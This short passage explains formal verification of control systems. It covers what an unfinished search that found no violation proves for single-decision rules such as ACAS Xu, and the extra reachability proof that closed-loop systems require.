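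An unfinished search that has found no violation proves the property only for the regions it has visited. For a rule about single decisions, such as the ACAS Xu rule, the proof is still valid for the states in those regions. For a closed loop, the engineer must also prove that the system cannot move from the visited regions into unvisited ones.
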